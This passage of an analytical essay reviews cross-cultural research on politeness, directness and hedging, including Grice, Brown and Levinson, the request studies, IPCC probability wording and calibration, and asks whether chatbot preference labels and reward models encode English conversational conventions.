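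"Could you close the door?" is literally a question about ability, but few people just answer "Yes". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, Grice was the first philosopher to analyse how listeners work out meanings that the words don't state. He started from the Cooperative Principle, which tells speakers to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Prince (1982), in *Grice and Universality*, lists the four maxims he placed under it:

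- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe is false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

If someone suggests going to the cinema and a friend replies "I have to study", the literal meaning of the reply has nothing to do with films. The person who made the suggestion assumes that the reply is relevant and infers that the friend is declining.

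With small changes, Grice's maxims would make a reasonable rubric for a chatbot's answers, but the rubric would favour English habits if the maxims only describe how English speakers behave. The anthropologist Elinor Ochs Keenan (1976), in *The universality of conversational postulates*, compared the maxims with ways of speaking in Madagascar and argued that the maxim of Quantity was not a basic norm there. Malagasy speakers regularly withheld information that their listeners needed.

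Prince discusses two of Keenan's examples. In the first, someone asks how to open a door and is told that it won't open unless one opens it from the inside. Strictly, that is also true of a sealed door. Prince assumes that the listener still concludes that opening it from the inside will work, because it would be remarkable if the listener learned nothing, and Keenan would surely have mentioned it. The listener must expect the speaker to give useful information, as Quantity requires, to draw that conclusion.

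In the second example, someone asks where a person's mother is, and the answer is that she is either in the house or at the market. An English listener would normally infer that the speaker doesn't know which. Keenan reported that Malagasy listeners don't usually infer this, because people gain prestige from knowing something others don't and are reluctant to share it. Prince replies that the speaker can gain prestige only if the listener notices that the speaker is holding something back, so the listener must know how much a full answer would contain.

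Prince makes a good case that Malagasy listeners use the maxim to interpret what they hear, but her argument doesn't refute Keenan's observation about behaviour. Two communities can draw inferences in the same way and still differ in how much they expect a speaker to tell them, and that difference is enough for premise 1.

Not all Malagasy speakers are indirect, however. *Norm-makers, norm-breakers* (Keenan, 1974) describes a small community on Madagascar's central plateau that had a norm against affronting anyone directly, which women often broke. Women dominated the situations that called for directness, while men dominated those that called for indirectness.

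Senft (2008), in *The case: The Trobriand Islanders vs H.P. Grice*, challenges Grice's maxims of Quality and Manner. The default way of speaking in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea is *biga sopa*, joking or indirect speech that the speaker doesn't vouch for. Prince could answer that people who have a name for such speech must be able to distinguish it from speech the speaker does vouch for. A newcomer would still be wrong to take every statement as a sincere report.

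### Face, and whose face it is

Grice's maxims explain how people understand hints but not why anyone would prefer to give them. The best-known explanation comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who published it as a long essay in 1978 and as the book *Politeness* in 1987. They built on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the self-image that people can lose, keep or improve when dealing with others. Tatton (2008), in *Could You, Perhaps, Pretty Please?*, summarises its two sides. Positive face is the wish for others to think well of us, and negative face is the wish to act without anyone imposing on us. Criticism threatens the listener's positive face, and a request threatens their negative face.

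Brown and Levinson ranked the ways of handling such a threat from the least cautious to the most. Here a speaker wants a lift to the station:

| Strategy | What the speaker says |
|---|---|
| Say it baldly | Drive me to the station. |
| Appeal to closeness (positive politeness) | You're a good friend. Drive me to the station, will you? |
| Show reluctance to impose (negative politeness) | Could you possibly drive me to the station? |
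| Hint | My train leaves in twenty minutes and there's no bus. |
| Avoid the threat | Nothing |

The choice depends on how serious the threat is, which they expressed as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the two people, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how much the act imposes in that culture. The larger W is, the further down the table the speaker goes. The formula has no units, but it implies that asking a stranger for a small favour can call for as much care as asking a friend for a large one.

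In Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness, everyone has face and makes the same kind of calculation, but communities can differ because they assign different values to distance, power and imposition. Brown and Levinson gave the example of a society with a norm of sincerity, where sincere disapproval would threaten face less than it does elsewhere.

Three linguists objected that Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness mistakes Western concerns for universal ones. Sachiko Ide argued that much Japanese politeness is a matter of choosing the forms that the speaker's place in the situation calls for, not a strategy for getting something done. Yoshiko Matsumoto added that acknowledging one's relationship to others matters more in Japanese than an individual's freedom from imposition. Even to say "Today is Saturday", which threatens nobody's face, a Japanese speaker has to choose a verb form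 that shows how they stand towards the listener. Yueguo Gu pointed out that a Chinese host who keeps pressing a guest to come to dinner is being polite, whereas on Brown and Levinson's account the host would be imposing on the guest.

Leech and Larina, in *Politeness: West and East*, accept that politeness varies between cultures but also think it has a universal character. For premise 1, it doesn't matter much who is right about universality, because the critics and Brown and Levinson disagree only about how deep the differences are. They all expect the same words to be polite in one place and not in another.

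### Comparing requests

Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper led the largest early attempt to measure how directness and politeness differ between communities, and published the results in 1989 as *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics: Requests and Apologies*. According to Indiana University, the study included speakers from the United States, Australia, England, Canada, Denmark, Germany and Israel. The researchers gave them written scenes with a line missing and asked them to fill it in. The scenes varied in how well the characters knew each other and in which of them had more power.

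The project sorted requests into nine levels, from most to least direct. *Request Strategies Across Languages* (2013) illustrates them with examples such as these:

| Group | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1. Imperative | Clean up this mess, please. |
| | 2. Naming the request | I'm asking you to clean up the kitchen. |
| | 3. Naming it with a hedge | I'd like to ask you to clean the kitchen. |
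| | 4. Obligation | You'll have to clean up the kitchen. |
| | 5. Wish | I really wish you'd clean up the kitchen. |
| Conventionally indirect | 6. Suggestion | How about cleaning up? |
| | 7. Asking about ability or willingness | Could you clean up the kitchen, please? |
| Hint | 8. Strong hint | You have left the kitchen in a right mess. |
| | 9. Mild hint | I'm a nun. (to a man who keeps bothering her) |

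The distribution of the three groups differed between languages:

| Language | Direct | Conventionally indirect | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian English | 10% | 82% | 8% |
| Canadian French | 24% | 69% | 7% |
| Hebrew | 33% | 59% | 8% |
| Argentinian Spanish | about 40% | 58% | 2% |

*Request Strategies Across Languages* gives 49% for direct requests in Spanish, but that would make the row add up to 109%. The figure of 40% is what remains if the other two percentages in the row are right. The Australian figures agree with *Australian English Requests*, from CARLA, a language centre at the University of Minnesota. It reports that 90% of requests were indirect in one way or the other.

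The gap between 10% and 33% is large, and English is at the indirect end. Many people assume the opposite, perhaps because English composition classes teach writers to state their thesis early. But a community that prefers to put the conclusion first doesn't necessarily prefer direct wording. For example, an Australian may open an essay with its conclusion but still ask a flatmate whether they "could possibly" wash up.

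All four groups used conventionally indirect requests most often, and direct requests were a minority in each. The averages don't show how much each group adapted to the situation. Australians used similar forms across situations, whereas speakers of Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish tended to be direct about small favours and indirect about large ones. A different selection of scenes would therefore have changed the Hebrew and Spanish percentages more than the Australian ones.

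House's work on English and German suggests that German speakers tend to be more direct and explicit than English speakers, pay more attention to content than to the listener, and use fewer set phrases. But the difference is one of degree. Ogiermann reports in *Politeness and in-directness across cultures* that conventionally indirect requests are the most frequent type in both German and English, while direct requests are said to play a central role in Polish and Russian.

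The widest gap is between Persian and American English. Tatton cites a 1993 comparison by Eslamirasekh in which Persian speakers made direct requests 70% of the time and North Americans 12%. Eslamirasekh suggested that Persian speakers value the group more and treat a direct request as a sign of closeness, since it assumes that the other person will want to help. This finding fits poorly with the common idea that group-minded cultures are indirect and individualistic ones direct.

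Tatton also doubts that written questionnaires capture what people say. Someone with time to think may write the answer that sounds proper, but may be blunter with a real flatmate. If people in all countries improve their answers equally, the comparison between countries is still valid, but nobody can tell from questionnaires alone whether they do.

Differing norms also cause misunderstandings between speakers of different languages outside questionnaires, though these don't always fit the stereotype. Rinnert describes how American and British teachers in Japan, herself included, were shocked when students handed them a paper and said "I want you to correct my English". She argues that both Japanese and English speakers vary their directness with the size of the favour and the relationship, so each can seem pushy to the other. Students may also be blunt in English because they have heard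 that English speakers always are. A labeller who imitates what they think is the norm of another language could make the same mistake.

In *Styles of language use*, Thomas Holtgraves (1997) used a questionnaire to ask people how often they spoke indirectly and how often they looked for hidden meanings in what others said. Koreans scored higher than Americans on both. The second result matters for judging answers because a reader who looks for hidden meanings may read criticism into a remark meant as plain information. But people tend to describe themselves by comparison with those around them, so scores from the two countries may not be on quite the same scale.

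### Polite without being obscure

Brown and Levinson's ranking implies that hints are more polite than questions such as "Could you...?", because hints leave the listener freer to ignore the request. Blum-Kulka (1987), in *Indirectness and politeness in requests*, tested this by having native speakers of Hebrew and English rate requests for politeness and indirectness. Both groups rated hints the most indirect, with an average of 7.1 in Hebrew and 6.4 in English. They rated conventionally indirect requests, such as "Could you...?", the most polite, although these averaged only 3.0 and 2.7 for indirectness, close to the direct end of the scale.

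Blum-Kulka attributed the result to the effort needed to interpret a hint. A listener recognises "Could you open the window?" as a request almost at once, but has to work out the purpose of "It's stuffy in here". The polite form shows consideration without requiring that effort. She also found that when people read "Can you open the window?" without any context, half of them thought it could be either a question or a request. When she added "please", everyone read it as a request.

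The Americans rated hints as more polite than the Israelis did. Blum-Kulka connected this with *dugri*, or straight talk, which Israelis associate with sincerity and solidarity. She left open whether cultures attach different weight to clarity or whether sparing the listener effort is part of politeness everywhere. Ratings from only two languages aren't enough to settle the question. If the second interpretation is right, an answer too vague to use would be impolite in any community, and a labeller who rejected it would not be enforcing a local taste.

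### Telling someone that their plan won't work

Most of this research is about getting people to do things, and the handbook article *Indirectness* confirms that scholars have concentrated on requests since the late 1970s. A chatbot mostly gives people information. Telling someone the boiling point of water when they ask for it imposes nothing on them and implies no fault, so Brown and Levinson's theory gives no reason to soften the answer. Matsumoto's example shows that even a neutral fact needs a level of formality in Japanese, which is a separate matter from how directly it is stated.

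Findings about requests are more likely to carry over when an answer contains bad news, advice or a correction. Suppose a user plans to open a coffee stall. The rent is €2,000 a month, and the user expects to sell 500 cups at a profit of €3 each before rent. That makes €1,500, so the stall would lose €500 a month. Three replies are possible:

| Reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Direct | This plan will lose money. The rent is €2,000 a month, and 500 cups will bring in only €1,500. |
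| Conventionally indirect | You might want to look at the rent again. It's €2,000 a month, and 500 cups will bring in only €1,500. |
| Hint | Have you thought about how many cups you'd need to sell to cover the rent? |

All three threaten positive face, because they imply that the user overlooked something basic. The first two also contain the same figures, so any user who reads them can see the problem. An English labeller may find the direct reply harsh, and an Israeli one may find "You might want to" evasive. If each prefers the reply the other dislikes, they disagree about manners and not about the quality of the advice. This is the convention argument's strongest case on directness. It also shows that labels from English speakers wouldn't necessarily make models blunter, and could make their criticism gentler than many Israeli or Russian users would like.

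The hint, by contrast, requires the user to divide 2,000 by 3, find that the stall must sell 667 cups, and compare this with the plan. A user who takes the question as small talk may sign the lease, so labellers in any community have a good reason to reject the hint.

Some research has studied criticism itself. *Realisation of requests and criticisms in Polish and British English* (2011) notes that speakers of Spanish, Greek, Polish, Russian and Hebrew use direct forms more than English speakers do, but that most of the evidence concerns requests. A community's directness in one kind of speech may not predict its directness in another. Israelis who value sincerity may well be frank in both requests and criticism, but a Persian speaker who feels close enough to a friend to tell them to pass the salt might still take great care over telling them that a business will fail.

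Directness also depends on the setting. Julia Hofweber found that most requests in business emails between people using English as a shared language were direct, and suggests that the writers prioritised getting the job done. Senior employees were more direct than junior ones, although this depended on their gender and background. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a budget may want the same businesslike tone, whatever they would accept from a neighbour. It is also unclear what social distance and power mean when one party is a program. A user may lose little face when software finds a mistake that no other person will see.

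### Forty-eight conversations in eight countries

*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests whether language models can identify which style of reply suits which country. With the help of four professors who study culture, the researchers chose six situations and a range of styles for each. Critical feedback, for example, can vary from polite to rude, and talk about achievements from proud to humble. They combined each situation with eight relationships, such as boss and employee or husband and wife, to get 48 conversations.

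OpenAI's o3 model wrote an opening line and five possible replies for each conversation, and the researchers checked all 240 replies. In one example, an employee asks what the boss thought of a slide deck. The boss's replies range from gently suggesting that it might benefit from less text to ordering the employee to revise a "horribly text-cluttered" deck at once. In every reply, the boss points out the same two faults, too much text and too few clear visuals.

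Twenty-four annotators, three each from America, India, China, Japan, Korea, the Netherlands, Mexico and Nigeria, picked the most appropriate reply for the culture they grew up in. Some of their choices matched earlier research, such as the Dutch annotators' preference for directness. Others depended on the relationship, with Indian annotators expecting more gratitude at work than at home.

Havaldar and colleagues then gave five models the country, the situation and the relationship, and asked them to choose a reply. On average, the models chose one within the accepted range 64% of the time for America and the Netherlands, but 49% for India. The ranking of countries varied between models. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did better for the Netherlands (73%) and Mexico (67%) than for America (63%). All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

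The difference of 15 points between America and India amounts to about seven conversations out of 48, and the scoring method could have produced some of it. For each conversation, Havaldar and colleagues numbered the replies from 1 to 5 and took the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of the annotators' choices. They accepted replies within μ ± 0.674σ, which would cover the middle half of a normal distribution, after rounding both ends of the range to whole numbers. A range from 1.25 to 2.67 accepts replies 1, 2 and 3, so a model choosing at random would be right 60% of the time. If all three annotators pick the same reply, only that reply is accepted, and a random choice would be right 20% of the time. A country whose annotators disagree more can therefore get a higher score even if the models are no better at judging its norms.

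With three annotators, the formula can also give odd results. If they choose replies 1, 3 and 5, it accepts 2, 3 and 4, so a model can be marked wrong for picking a reply that an annotator chose and right for picking one that nobody chose. The three Americans were all volunteers at the researchers' own university, so the results for "America" may not represent the country as a whole.

Only one of the six styles is directness itself, and its replies differ in certainty as well as directness. In one conversation, a neighbour who knows that a storm has damaged a shared roof can say so plainly or give the most indirect reply, "I'm not certain, but I've heard our roof might be affected". Havaldar and colleagues intended the replies to convey the same message, but the indirect one expresses a doubt that the neighbour doesn't have. Someone who rejects it may not object to indirectness and may just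 want to know that the roof is damaged.

Havaldar and colleagues used only English conversations, partly because people from many cultures use chatbots in English. But annotators may apply different norms in English than in their first language, a possibility Walker allowed for by asking about Korean and English separately. None of the eight relationships involves a chatbot, either. The annotators judged what a boss, a neighbour or a grandparent should say, and someone who expects tact from a neighbour may not mind a chatbot saying directly that the roof needs repair.

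## Whether hedges mean the same thing in different languages

A neighbour who has seen the damaged roof but says "I'm not certain" is being tactful, but a listener who takes the words literally will think the neighbour has doubts. The applied linguist Ken Hyland, who published a book on hedging in scientific articles in 1998, described several uses of hedges. Writers can use them to match a claim to the strength of the evidence, to protect themselves if the claim turns out to be wrong, or to show readers that they are free to disagree. If a hedge is only a courtesy, readers can infer little from it about how likely the claim is to be true.

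Premise 1 of the convention argument could hold for expressed certainty in two ways. Communities might differ in how often they hedge, or they might hedge equally often but understand the same expression differently.

### How often writers hedge

Vold, in *Modalité épistémique et discours scientifique*, compared expressions of uncertainty in French, Norwegian and English research articles from linguistics and medicine. The French articles contained significantly fewer than the English and Norwegian ones. Vold found no major difference in frequency between the two disciplines, or between male and female authors.

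Discipline had more effect on how authors used hedges. Medical authors mostly used them to put forward hypotheses, qualify conclusions and admit the limits of a method. Linguists also hedged hypotheses and conclusions, but they used hedges to soften criticism of colleagues too. The differences between languages were smaller in medicine, which Vold attributes to medicine being the more international field. Vold counted only a selection of expressions, so authors who expressed doubt in other ways would look more certain than they were.

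Hu and Cao (2011), in *Hedging and boosting in abstracts of applied linguistics articles*, compared 649 abstracts from eight journals in the same discipline. Authors in English-language journals hedged markedly more than authors in Chinese-language ones. Hu and Cao discuss several possible reasons, including different rhetorical habits, different beliefs about knowledge and some authors' limited command of English. They also found that authors reporting empirical research used significantly more boosters than authors of other articles. That could be good calibration, since data often justify a firmer claim.

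Neither comparison shows who was better calibrated. Suppose French authors mark 20 claims per article as uncertain and English authors mark 30. Nobody can tell whether the French authors were overconfident or the English authors too cautious without checking how many of the claims were correct.

### What "likely" means

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings. For example, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "unlikely" means one below 33%. Budescu and his colleagues tested whether the public understands the words this way, in a survey described in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016). They collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. People read eight sentences from the reports and estimated the probability each was meant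 to convey.

In every sample, people took the IPCC's probability terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When they had only a separate table of definitions, about 19% of their estimates for "very likely" and 16% for "very unlikely" fell within the official range. For a second group, who saw the range printed beside the term in each sentence, the figures were 37% and 32%, so most estimates were still outside the range. Printing the range also made interpretations more alike across languages.

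The official ranges were part of the problem. Budescu and his colleagues used American responses to work out ranges closer to everyday usage, then checked them against British and Australian responses. About 40% of estimates fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones.

Budescu describes these patterns as remarkably stable across languages. But readers of two languages can share a pattern and still disagree about what a word means. For example, both groups may read "very likely" as closer to 50% than intended, but one may take it to mean 80% and the other 70%.

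*Lost in translation?* (Harris, Corner and colleagues, 2013) found differences of this sort between China and Britain. Participants read the IPCC's seven probability phrases without context and gave the number that best matched each. The first experiment compared psychology students at a university in London and one in Shandong, and the second compared visitors to a park in London and one in Jinan. The table gives the median Chinese interpretations of three phrases.

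| IPCC phrase | Official Chinese version | Intended probability | Students | Park visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | *jīhū quèdìng* | above 99% | 86.5% | 80% |
| Very likely | *hěn kěnéng* | above 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Likely | *kěnéng* | above 66% | 50% | 50% |

The Chinese interpretations of these phrases were further from the IPCC's intentions than the British ones. The students in Shandong put the phrases an average of 20 percentage points from the middle of the scale, compared with 32 for the students in London. Only 6% of the Shandong students ranked all seven phrases in the intended order, and only 37% of the London students did. British readers also had trouble with the phrases for low probabilities. One person in the London park said that "exceptionally unlikely" deserved a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

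Some of the gap comes from translation. *Kěnéng* can also mean "possible", and Harris and colleagues cite earlier research in which Chinese speakers used it for probabilities from 20% to 95%. The official translation of "unlikely", *bù kěnéng*, literally means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. Harris and colleagues replaced *bù kěnéng* with a better translation in their main comparison, but they couldn't separate the remaining effects of translation from those of culture.

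Either way, a literal translation can change how sure a claim sounds. They recommend adding numbers, which need no translation.

### Whether people are as sure as they should be

A number has the same meaning everywhere, but the people who give it may not be equally reliable. In *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989) asked two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether potatoes grow best in cool or warm climates. Participants chose an answer and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they were right.

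Yates and colleagues measured overconfidence by subtracting the share of correct answers from the average probability participants assigned to their answers. The median was 13.4 percentage points for 62 people in Beijing, 7.2 for 44 students in Michigan and 8.4 for 92 students in Hokkaido, Japan. The Chinese participants were completely certain in nearly half of their judgements, and about 83% of those answers were correct.

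The Chinese participants' probabilities were still about as accurate overall. To measure overall error, Yates and colleagues took the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average error has three parts:

error = V − D + C

V is the variance of the outcomes, p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. D measures discrimination, which is high when answers given different probabilities really do differ in how often they are correct. C measures miscalibration, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the share of correct answers at that probability. These are the results for all the judgements in the Chinese and American groups:

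| | Chinese | American |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of outcomes (V) | 0.2174 | 0.2189 |
| Discrimination (D) | 0.0205 | 0.0126 |
| Miscalibration (C) | 0.0289 | 0.0141 |
| Error (V − D + C) | 0.2258 | 0.2204 |

Poorer calibration added 0.0148 to the Chinese group's error relative to the American group's, but better discrimination offset about half of that. The groups did not differ significantly in overall error.

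The formula also shows why calibration can't be the only standard. The Chinese group answered 68% of the questions correctly. Someone who gave each of their answers a probability of 68% would have been perfectly calibrated and had an error of 0.2174, slightly lower than the group's. But because the probabilities were all the same, they wouldn't have helped anyone decide which answers to check.

In another experiment, Yates and colleagues asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained a quantity, such as the area of Australia. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but it did so about 56% of the time for Chinese students and 48% for Americans. Both groups were far too sure, and the difference between them was small compared with their shared error.

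Many psychologists have reported that East Asians are less overconfident than Westerners, which seems to contradict these results. Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018), in *Overconfidence is universal?*, point out that researchers use "overconfidence" to mean overestimating how well one performs, overestimating how one ranks against others, or being surer of any belief than the evidence allows. In the last sense, a driver can be overconfident about being worse than average. In experiments in Japan, Hong Kong and Canada, they found that overconfidence varied with the task and with whether people were paid for accuracy, and that people were sometimes underconfident.

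In *Cultural Differences in Overconfidence*, Moore, Dev and Goncharova (2018) found no systematic cultural difference in how people overestimated their performance or rank, but people from collectivistic cultures, which traditionally emphasise the group, were more likely to be too sure of their beliefs. This fits Yates's comparison of Chinese and American participants, but not the Japanese results, which closely resembled the American ones.

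The language in which someone answers may also matter. In *Culture and Probability Judgment Accuracy*, researchers randomly assigned 195 bilingual Mexican Americans to answer in English or Spanish, and found a difference between the two groups like those others had found between cultural groups. But Yates and colleagues cite earlier work in which Southeast Asians were more overconfident than Britons whether the questions were in English or in their own languages.

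Based on their results, Yates and colleagues warned that if events one group rates as 90% likely happen 85% of the time, and events another group rates the same way happen 75% of the time, a listener who takes both groups at face value will misjudge at least one of them. Using numbers solves the translation problem that Harris and colleagues found, but it can't make the speaker well calibrated.

### One model in five languages

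Researchers can use a language model to compare languages without changing the speaker. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave three models from 2024 the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt included ten example answers, five expressing certainty and five expressing uncertainty, to get the models to do the same in their own answers. Three annotators per language rated the expressions that OpenAI's GPT-4o produced, and Rathi and colleagues sorted these expressions into hedges, boosters and a moderate group for phrases such as "It is most likely".

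In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were hedges, compared with 4% in English. Boosters made up 80% in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English. According to the linguistic research that Rathi and colleagues review, Japanese speakers also hedge routinely, and German and Mandarin speakers also use more boosters. If so, people can hedge often without having low confidence, since Yates's Japanese students were about as overconfident as his American ones.

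These percentages exclude answers in which GPT-4o included no expression of certainty. It included one in 77% of its Japanese answers but only 29% of its English and 23% of its Mandarin answers, so the figure of 80% boosters applies to less than a quarter of the Mandarin answers.

The comparison also depends on how annotators sorted the phrases. *To omou* ("I think") was among GPT-4o's most frequent Japanese hedges, but the annotators put the French *je pense que* and the German *ich denke, dass*, which mean much the same, in the moderate group. Japanese speakers may well hear *to omou* as weaker. But Rathi and colleagues chose annotators partly because their ratings of a trial set matched the researchers' own, so the boundary may also reflect what the researchers expected.

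To see how people respond to these expressions, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 French-English, 45 German-English and 45 Japanese-English bilinguals. They left out Mandarin because the models produced so few hedges in it. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Below each question was the beginning of a model's answer, such as "It is most likely...", without the answer itself. Participants decided whether to use the model's answer or look up the answer later.

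The Japanese–English bilinguals relied on the model more in Japanese than in English after every kind of expression, including hedges. Rathi and colleagues then multiplied how often people relied on answers with boosters by how often such answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on answers with boosters | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
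| Answers with boosters were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Risk of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

Multiplying the reliance rate by the error rate gives a risk of 0.789 × 0.1485 = 0.117 for Japanese and 0.663 × 0.1126 = 0.075 for English, so the Japanese risk is about 1.57 times the English one. Reliance was 1.19 times as high in Japanese and the error rate was 1.32 times as high, so the difference in error rates contributed more to the gap than the difference in reliance. GPT-4o answered 77% of all the questions correctly in Japanese and 81% in English, which may explain some of the extra mistakes.

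The English reliance figure averages all three groups of bilinguals, so comparing the columns partly means comparing different people. French speakers responded to French and English expressions in much the same way, so their low figure may mean only that they trusted the model less in both languages. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones. That is reasonable here because participants couldn't see the answers, but in ordinary use people might notice some mistakes.

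The product applies only to answers that contain a booster. To estimate the risk from boosters across all answers with an expression of certainty, we also have to multiply by the share that contain a booster, which in English gives 0.42 × 7.5%, or about 3.1%. The Japanese risk would be lower than this if fewer than about 27% of the Japanese expressions were boosters. A full comparison would also have to include wrong answers that contained hedges or moderate expressions and that people relied on anyway. Rathi and colleagues conclude that frequent hedging in Japanese doesn't protect readers, because the readers rely on hedged answers more.

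### How sure a model seems to its readers

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked people how confident an answer sounded rather than whether they would use it. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote answers at four levels of certainty in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin. The researchers picked 80 answers in each language, 560 in total, and recruited ten native speakers per language. For every answer, the speakers estimated the lowest and highest probability of being correct that the model seemed to give it.

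Terranova and colleagues summarised the ranges for each expression with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two parameters, α and β, determine its shape, and its mean is α / (α + β). Beta(4, 1) and Beta(16, 4) both have a mean of 0.8, but Beta(4, 1) is nearly twice as spread out, so it would suit an expression whose meaning is vaguer or more disputed.

They fitted the curve by choosing the α and β that maximized the sum of log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the proportion of the curve within annotator i's range. If all the ranges overlap, a narrow spike within the overlap fits best, however wide the individual ranges are. The curves may therefore make some expressions look more precise than they seemed to the annotators.

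The languages differed significantly at every level of certainty, and most at the two extremes. Japanese annotators gave the strongest expressions lower probabilities than annotators in the other six languages did. Italian and Hindi annotators gave the weakest expressions higher probabilities than the rest. One level up from the weakest, however, English and German annotators gave higher probabilities than Italian and Hindi annotators, so the Italian and Hindi tendency toward higher probabilities does not extend to all hedges.

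Terranova and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to write a separate set of expressions for each of the seven languages, rather than translating one set. For several of the languages, native speakers did not see the expressions until they rated them. Japanese readers may interpret strong wording more cautiously, or GPT-5 mini may have written weaker expressions when asked for strong ones in Japanese.

The way the researchers screened annotators could have hidden some differences between languages. They excluded people who gave a high-certainty expression a minimum below 40% or a low-certainty one a maximum above 60%. This removed three Hindi annotators, two Chinese and one Japanese, but none in the European languages. Some of the six may have been careless, but others may have interpreted the expressions differently, which is what the researchers wanted to find.

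Speakers of the same language also disagreed. For a quarter of the Japanese expressions, the annotators' ranges fell into two separate groups. One such expression meant roughly "I can't say for certain, but it may be A". Some annotators thought the two hedges together expressed almost no confidence, while others thought they expressed low to moderate confidence.

The Japanese findings from the two experiments seem at first to conflict. If strong expressions sound less certain in Japanese, people should rely on them less, but Rathi's participants relied on them more.

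The results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Someone who thinks a model sounds 75% sure about the capital of Kiribati may still use its answer because it isn't worth looking up, while another person may want the model to sound 95% sure. The experiments also used different expressions and different people, and Terranova's Japanese results come from only nine annotators.

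Rathi and colleagues suggest that Japanese readers discount hedges because they see so many of them. That would explain why people relied more on hedged answers in Japanese, but not why they also relied more on boosted ones. A general readiness to accept answers in Japanese would explain both, even if readers find the boosters less emphatic. To test this, researchers could show the same bilinguals the same expressions and ask both how sure the model seems and whether they would use its answer.

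### A shared standard in local words

Confidence should match accuracy in every language, but the words that convey a given degree of confidence can differ between languages.

Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time about a certain kind of question. In English, its answers might be worded with "very likely". The literal Chinese translation, *hěn kěnéng*, would suggest a probability of only 70% to a typical participant in Harris's experiments. *Jīhū quèdìng*, "almost certain", comes closer to 90%, with medians of 86.5% and 80%. A labeller who judged the Chinese answers by their literal English translations might mark down "almost certain" as overconfident, even though it is better calibrated for Chinese readers.

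No phrase will suit everyone, because interpretations vary so much within each language. A number beside the phrase helps, as Budescu found, but the number has to be accurate. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and found that the models' stated percentages were even less well calibrated than their verbal expressions. Calibration was better in English than in the other languages, though the gap with French was not significant. Developers would therefore need to check a model's stated confidence against its accuracy in each language.

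They would also have to decide which effect on readers they want. Well-calibrated wording lets people judge correctly how sure the model is, but they may still rely on it too much. If Japanese readers use an answer however doubtful it sounds, changing the hedge may do little to protect them.

Wierzbicka's objection that English speakers mistake their own habits for a neutral standard still applies to how often people say how certain they are. Someone who states only what they know can be well calibrated without ever saying "probably". An "I think" that readers recognise as good manners doesn't change how strongly they believe the claim, so there is no need to remove it for the sake of calibration.

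Premise 5, that the rewarded conventions are not in themselves better reasoning, therefore holds for labellers who prefer the amount of hedging usual in English, but not for those who prefer answers that leave readers with the right amount of confidence. A reward model that applied the English habit to every language could make answers less well calibrated for their readers.

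## What human and automated preference labels reward

A reward model can learn English habits of hedging only if its labels reflect them. According to the convention argument, the labels do reflect them, because the people and models that produce the labels, and the instructions they follow, mostly share one set of conventions (premise 3). Reward models then learn to treat those conventions as quality, according to the same argument (premise 4).

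### Who supplies the labels

Premise 3 fits the older public datasets fairly well. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) describes current preference datasets as almost exclusively English. PRISM, a 2024 dataset, drew on a wider group of people. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the original PRISM study had 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Each wrote a prompt, rated answers from up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. But *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another dataset, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries and having too few people from any one country to train a model for that country.

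Newer datasets cover more countries and languages. Zhang and colleagues' own dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website that collects preferences on French-language prompts. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 12.9% of the annotators for multilingual prompts were in China, 7.1% in South Korea and 4.4% in Japan, though the general and science prompts had no annotators in China or Japan.

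Premise 3 therefore describes some datasets fairly well and others poorly. Companies also train on labels they keep private, and people in five countries may have learned to write in similar schools, so a list of countries is weak evidence. It is easier to measure what the labels reward.

### Early evidence on confident answers

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone makes mistakes harder to notice. They told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and with uncertainty, and hid this instruction from the crowdworkers who checked the answers for errors. When the researchers checked a subset themselves, they found that the crowdworkers had missed many factual errors, and had missed more of them in assertive answers.

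The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. But the crowdworkers treated tone as evidence of accuracy and thought the cautious answers contained more errors.

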